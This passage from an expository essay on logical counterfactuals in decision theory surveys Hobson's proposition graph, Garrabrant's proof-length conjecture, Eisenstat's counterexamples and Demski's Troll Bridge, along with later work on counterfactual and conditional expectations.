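But the answer depends on the choice of C. The only neighbours of q are p and ¬¬q, so C could contain only these two statements. Then ¬¬p belongs to B, because it has a proof through ¬¬⊤, and the step from ¬¬p to ¬¬q leads from B into C. That step uses q ≡ p, so Bunthut's procedure now bans the rule by which p determines q. The answer also depends on the choices in step 5. With the larger C, the definition gives no answer if we negate p but keep ¬¬p. This produces a contradiction, because ¬¬p becomes ¬⊤ once ¬p is equivalent to ⊤.

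Bunthut got stuck because the definition covers counterfactuals whose premise is a set of statements, each affirmed or negated, whereas an agent wants to suppose one statement, such as "A() = 10". Someone still has to specify which C and which negations go with that statement. Bunthut suggests looking for restrictions that guarantee a definite answer, adding others that game theory needs, and then proving that all the remaining choices agree. Bunthut also accepts that a single premise may not determine a unique answer without more information about the context.

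### Darmani's objection and a related method for programs

Darmani's objection that hypergraphs make single-premise rules unnecessary depends on whether Bunthut was right that such rules keep the two sides of the cut apart. Hobson's single-premise rules still let the two sides mix. From any statement x beyond the cut, one can move to x ∧ ⊤ and then follow the proof of a theorem t from B inside the conjunction, which gives x ∧ t, unless the ban blocks one of the steps. No step on this path has two premises, but the last node contains both x and t. It is therefore mainly the ban that keeps the two sides apart, and a similar ban might work on a hypergraph. Darmani's objection seems right to that extent, though it doesn't help choose C.

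Darmani also mentioned a draft paper on what looked like the same problem, for the logical systems that describe programming languages. *Demystifying Dependence* (Koppel and Jackson, 2020), probably the published version, defines what it means for a property of a program to depend on one of its parts. It represents a derivation as a machine that runs step by step, replaces a step with a permitted alternative, and lets the machine continue. In one example, the machine checks a list of definitions in order and records those that are well typed, meaning that their parts fit together. A definition G uses an earlier definition F. Forcing the check of F to fail makes the check of G fail too, so whether G is well typed depends on whether F is. This is a counterfactual about a fact that the type system proves.

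The method works there because the machine is deterministic and checks each definition only once, so it cannot prove F well typed by another route. Proof search, by contrast, involves open-ended choices. To handle a logic that verifies programs, Koppel and Jackson first had to remove these choices, for example by requiring the programmer to supply a fact that stays true throughout each loop. They call their state machines a poor fit for the unrestricted logic and mention preliminary work on a version based on derivation trees. They also found that a program's text does not determine which alternative steps to permit. Someone has to specify these separately, or a question about dependence may have several answers. Bunthut's choice of C and of the statements to negate presents much the same difficulty.

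Bunthut nevertheless thought that a completed definition might explain why logical inductors often give intuitive answers to logical counterfactuals when run for a short time. Logical inductors are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as they compute. If the premise is closer to the conclusion than the axioms are, Bunthut suggests, the algorithm will probably find the path from the premise before it finds a proof from the axioms. The cut would ensure that the algorithm never finds the proof from the axioms, however long it runs.

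## Whether distance in the graph gives the right counterfactuals

Hobson wanted to base logical counterfactuals on something similar to proof length. Researchers around MIRI had tried this four years earlier and had found cases where it gives the wrong answer.

### Garrabrant's conjecture

At a MIRI workshop on decision theory in May 2015, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ. Most of the participants expected to refute this quickly. When they couldn't, they began to call it the "Trolljecture".

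Garrabrant deliberately left his proposal informal. "Much shorter" might mean half as long, and he specified no proof system. He explained "legitimate" only by examples. For example, if someone found a fast algorithm for 3SAT, a standard hard problem, it would follow that P = NP, whether or not P = NP is true. It would not follow that P ≠ NP, although classical logic allows this inference too if the algorithm can't exist.

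The conjecture gives the right answer in the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the agent takes 5, the shortest disproof of "A() = 10" has 1,000 lines, and a proof that taking 10 yields 10 has only 20, because it follows directly from the environment's code. Adding those 20 lines to a proof that taking 10 yields 0 would give a disproof of "A() = 10", so the proof that taking 10 yields 0 must have at least about 980 lines. The same is true of any proof that taking 10 does not yield 10. The claim that taking 10 yields 10 is therefore far easier to prove than its opposite and meets Garrabrant's condition. The claim that taking 10 yields 0 does not, because its opposite follows immediately from the 20-line proof.

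### Eisenstat's counterexample

Sam Eisenstat found a case where the condition picks out the wrong conditional. He presents it in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, with these two programs:

```
U():  if A() = 1:
          if PA is consistent, return 10
          otherwise return 0
      otherwise return 5

A():  if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10", return 1
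      otherwise return 2
```

The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Since PA is consistent, we would expect action 1 to have yielded 10, but PA proves that action 1 yields 0. To see why, let T be PA plus the assumption that A() = 1 and U() ≠ 0.

1. T proves that PA is consistent, because otherwise action 1 would have yielded 0.
2. T proves that the agent's search succeeded, because the agent takes action 1 only in that case. So PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 10.
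3. PA can check a successful search, so PA also proves A() = 1, and therefore U() = 10.
4. PA thus proves the extra assumption of T. Being consistent, it does not also refute it, so T is consistent.
5. T has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind can do that only if it is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes the extra assumption, which means that it proves A() = 1 → U() = 0.

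PA does not prove the opposite conditional, that action 1 yields something other than 0, because the two conditionals together would refute A() = 1, and PA cannot refute that. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the search would succeed and the agent would take action 1. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take action 1, it would therefore prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. Since the wrong conditional has a proof and its opposite has none, Garrabrant's condition holds however one defines "much shorter". By the same reasoning, PA would have been inconsistent if the agent had taken action 1.

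Eisenstat avoids comparing a finite length with an infinite one by limiting the agent's search to proofs of length at most n. PA can then prove both conditionals, but the length of the wrong one's proof grows only with the logarithm of n. Every proof of the right one is longer than n, because the agent would find any shorter proof and take action 1.

He says the problem is in step 2, which infers from the action that the search succeeded. The inference is logically valid but "causally backwards", because the search causes the action. In a causal graph, Pearl's surgery would cut this link.

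### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) turns Eisenstat's results into a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and not crossing is worth 0. In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent looks for proofs of what each action yields and takes the action with the highest proven utility.

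Let K be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves K and that the agent crosses.
2. By the agent's code, PA must also have proved a better result for crossing, either 10 or 0. Together with K, this refutes the statement that the agent crosses.
3. A refuted premise implies anything, so PA proves that crossing yields 10. The agent's search finds this proof, and PA can check that the agent then crosses. PA has now proved both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, so it is inconsistent.
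4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if PA proves K, K is true. PA has proved □K → K, and by Löb's theorem it proves K.

The agent finds the proof of K and doesn't cross the bridge. Demski objects that the agent is certain the bridge would explode, when it ought to be unsure. He doesn't object to the decision itself, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and an agent that relies on proofs in PA can't establish that.

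A commenter thought the reasoning was sane because an agent that crosses must have proved its own consistency, so it must be inconsistent. Demski replied with an analogy from chess. A player who wants to know where a move leads shouldn't assume that only a bad player would make it and more bad moves will follow. Otherwise, the move might look bad only because the player avoids it. In the later discussion, he said he could see himself accepting the proof-based agent's reasoning, but not that of an agent that uses probabilities.

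That second agent gives probability zero to anything its logic refutes. If it gives probability zero to crossing or to staying, it takes that action, which is a form of the chicken rule. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility and stays if there is a tie. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the zero-probability rule. Suppose again that the agent's logic proves K. The agent then expects −10 from crossing, so it can cross only because of the zero-probability rule, in which case the bridge explodes. K is therefore true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem the agent's logic proves K.

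The size of the loss makes no difference. If an explosion lost the agent only 0.000001, an ordinary calculation would favour crossing unless the agent were more than 99.99999 per cent sure of the explosion. The agent still doesn't cross, because it has a proof and so assigns probability 1 to the explosion.

Demski says the problem "was originally invented to counter proof-length counterfactuals", which he regards as a generalisation of the chicken rule. The chicken rule keeps an agent from proving that it won't take an action, and a proof-length criterion is meant to discount such proofs when they are long. Neither addresses a short proof that infers a defect in the agent from the action.

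*Troll Bridge* also describes an agent based on logical induction that crosses safely for a long time, then finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing. *Passing Troll Bridge* argues that this need not happen to every such agent. One variant limits how many bets can push its probabilities towards what it has proved, so it might find a proof of K and still not fully believe K. Demski later called escapes of this kind unprincipled, because making the agent's beliefs follow logic more closely would improve those beliefs but worsen its decision.

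### The same problem in Hobson's graph

Eisenstat's first counterexample is also a counterexample to using distance in the proposition graph to choose counterfactuals. This argument is not in Hobson's or Demski's posts, but it uses only what they established. Hobson's graph for PA has a path between two statements exactly when PA proves them equivalent. PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 0", so this conditional is at a finite distance from ⊤. PA does not prove "A() = 1 → U() = 10", so that conditional is at an infinite distance. If the nearer conditional is the true counterfactual, then U() would be 0 if A() were 1.

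Measuring from the premise to each possible result, instead of from ⊤, doesn't help. PA proves that action 1 yields 0, and U returns 0 only if the agent takes action 1, so PA proves "A() = 1" and "U() = 0" equivalent, and a path joins them. "U() = 10" also requires action 1, so PA refutes it, which puts it in the component of ⊥. "A() = 1" is in neither that component nor the component of ⊤, so "U() = 10", the result that seems right, is infinitely far from the premise.

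Hobson's plan to average over equivalent theories can't change this. His translations neither merge nor split components, so in every equivalent theory the wrong conditional stays connected to the translation of ⊤ and the right one stays disconnected from it. Averaging 2⁻ᵈ, where d is the distance, therefore gives the wrong conditional a positive score and the right one zero. Changing the weights affects only the size of the positive score.

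The version with a limited search is less clear-cut, because both conditionals then lie at finite distances and averaging could in principle reverse their order. But the rule that puts the right conditional one edge from ⊤ takes about as many bits to write as the rule that does the same for the wrong one, so there is no obvious reason why simplicity would favour the right answer.

### A stronger theory and a revised conjecture

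If an observer adds the axiom that PA is consistent, the right conditional follows from the code of U in a few steps. The wrong one is still a theorem, but its proof has to use the incompleteness theorem. The stronger theory proves both, so it refutes "A() = 1", and proof length can separate them much as it does in five-and-ten. However, the observer has to trust a stronger theory than the agent does. If the agent adopts that theory too, someone can rewrite the environment to test the theory's consistency, and the counterexample works again.

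Conversations with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at a later MIRI workshop led to a revised conjecture that uses such theories. Let S be a set of axioms that includes the counterfactual premise, and let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from S. The value of φ is then

d(¬φ) / (d(¬φ) + d(φ))

If the shortest proof of "U() = 10" has length 20 and the shortest proof of its negation has length 180, "U() = 10" gets a value of 180/200, or 0.9. The formula works even if S is inconsistent, because it uses the lengths of the proofs, not just whether they exist. The revised conjecture is that the right counterfactuals about an agent's actions are those with high values once the theory is strong enough.

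How close these values can get to 0 or 1 depends on the length of the shortest proof of ⊥ from S. If that length is N, every value lies between 1/(N + 2) and (N + 1)/(N + 2). For N = 8, the range is 0.1 to 0.9. Assuming that 1 + 1 = 3 therefore gives no values very close to 0 or 1, while assuming that Fermat's Last Theorem is false could give many. Mathematicians don't always reason this way. They worked fairly coherently in naive set theory before Russell noticed its contradiction, even though the proof of that contradiction is short.

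The values also depend on the choice of axioms. A commenter pointed out that mathematicians often add useful theorems to their starting assumptions, and that the contradiction in Eisenstat's example is much easier to reach if the incompleteness theorem is one of those assumptions. Hobson hoped to remove this arbitrariness by averaging.

Eisenstat then found a second counterexample, to a version of the conjecture that assumes PA is sound and not merely consistent. Let X be an arithmetical statement with no proof or disproof shorter than L, even assuming that PA is sound. Action a yields 10 if X is true and 0 if X is false, and any other action yields 5. The agent takes a only if PA has a proof shorter than L that a yields 10. There is no such proof, so the agent takes another action, b.

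If we add the premise that the agent takes a, the agent's code implies that the short proof exists. Since PA is sound, a yields 10. This argument takes only a few lines, and it also works if X is false and a would really have yielded 0. One commenter at first accepted the result, since the action could be a sign that X is true, but then noticed that the same inference from action back to mathematics had broken the original conjecture. The post that proposed the revision now has a note saying that the revision fails.

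*Counterfactual Induction* adapts logical induction to assign values to statements in impossible worlds, based on the lengths of disproofs. These values can't always be probabilities. For example, if exactly one of four events will happen, and the statement "one of these three will happen" has value ½ for each choice of three, the four values add up to 2. Probabilities would add up to 3, because each event belongs to three of the four groups.

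### Cutting the backward link

Eisenstat's diagnosis suggests removing edges instead of measuring them differently. In his example, one would disconnect "A() = 1" from the success of the agent's search and then set "A() = 1" to ⊤. The code of U would still imply that the agent gets 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, and PA would not settle which case holds. That seems a reasonable answer given what PA can prove.

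The difficulty is knowing which connections to cut. Edges in Hobson's graph run both ways, so the step from search to action is the same connection as the step from action to search. *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds*, an alternative from the same line of research at MIRI, assumes a directed acyclic graph over logical sentences. A causal chain must account for any sentence on which the counterfactual world differs from the actual one, and the two worlds must disagree at every link. That would rule out the inference from action back to search, provided someone could specify which sentences cause which. Bunthut's cut sets leave a similar choice open.

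### Whether the verdict on Troll Bridge is wrong

All these objections assume that the counterfactual in Troll Bridge is mistaken. One commenter on Demski's post denied this. The commenter argued that if a theory neither proves nor refutes a statement, supposing the statement true should give the same result as adding it as an axiom, just as supposing the axiom of choice in ZF (the usual axioms of set theory without choice) gives ZFC. On this view, PA would be inconsistent if the agent crossed, and the agent's only flaw is that it is too cautious. An agent that gave the consistency of PA a probability between 0 and 1 might cross. Sauer, another commenter, also expected an agent that was confident but not certain of its consistency to cross, because the expected utility would be above zero.

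Demski replied that he didn't totally disagree, but that uncertainty doesn't solve the agent's problem, since it may refuse to cross even if an explosion is only slightly worse than staying. He added the probabilistic argument to his post in response. He was more willing to say that Troll Bridge is too hard a test for counterfactuals than to call this counterfactual reasonable.

Hobson's graph fits the commenter's position well. PA doesn't refute "A() = 1" in Eisenstat's first example, so adding the rule A() = 1 ≡ ⊤ doesn't make the graph collapse. The rule connects "U() = 0" and "PA is inconsistent" to ⊤. Someone who accepts that answer needs a new method only for premises that the theory refutes. But the theory does refute the premise in the version with a limited search, and the proof-length criterion gives the same strange answer there.

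Nobody seems to have raised any of this with Hobson. His three posts appear to have drawn no comments. The responses elsewhere were the question on the writing-day roundup about the graph's purpose and Bunthut's attempt to build on the graph. Eisenstat's counterexamples addressed Garrabrant's conjecture and its revision, and Hobson never stated a criterion precise enough to refute.

### Later views

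In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski suggests that the search for objectively correct counterfactuals was a mistake. He credits Eisenstat with the view that counterfactuals are a more general framework that doesn't need objectively correct answers. Demski compares this to probability theory, which limits how beliefs can fit together but doesn't determine which beliefs to start from. A theory of counterfactuals might likewise consist of a few constraints. One is that if B would follow from A, and A is true, then B must be true. An agent can therefore test its beliefs about what would follow from an action by taking it.

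Demski also argues that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional expectations, meaning what it would expect if it learned that it had taken a given action. Otherwise someone could offer it a series of bets that it is sure to lose. But an agent that calculates its counterfactual expectations from its conditional ones fails Troll Bridge, so he proposes keeping the two equal in real situations without calculating one from the other.

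Suppose an agent expects 10 from crossing and 0 from staying. If it imagines having proved K, its conditional expectation for crossing falls, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. It would then still cross, for an ordinary reason, and the bridge would hold. The argument from □K to K fails, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply, and the two expectations never differ in practice.

Demski acknowledged that he had not worked out such a theory in detail. A reader objected that a fixed belief in 10 does not explain how an agent should think, and that the agent needs some way to correct its counterfactuals when they are wrong. If Demski is right, though, Hobson was trying to solve a harder problem than necessary. An agent's counterfactuals could depend partly on an arbitrary starting point, as its probabilities do, and there would be less need to remove that dependence by averaging.

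About five years after his series, Hobson posted a question on LessWrong, *How Counterfactual Are Logical Counterfactuals*, about what happens when we suppose something like π = 3. One response was that there is still no satisfactory treatment of bounded rationality, the study of agents that can't work out everything their beliefs imply.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when an agent would choose not to modify itself. Their agent evaluates each action by its expected utility conditional on the statement "I do this". They point out that if the agent doesn't yet know its own policy, that statement is neither a contradiction nor a tautology, so the agent can condition on it without supposing anything it knows to be false. They also cite Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, which removes an obstacle to earlier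 work on self-trust. The obstacle in Troll Bridge remains, because there the theorem applies to the agent's proofs and the agent's probabilities follow them. Conditioning in this way also doesn't help with Hobson's original question, which concerns premises that the reasoner has already refuted.
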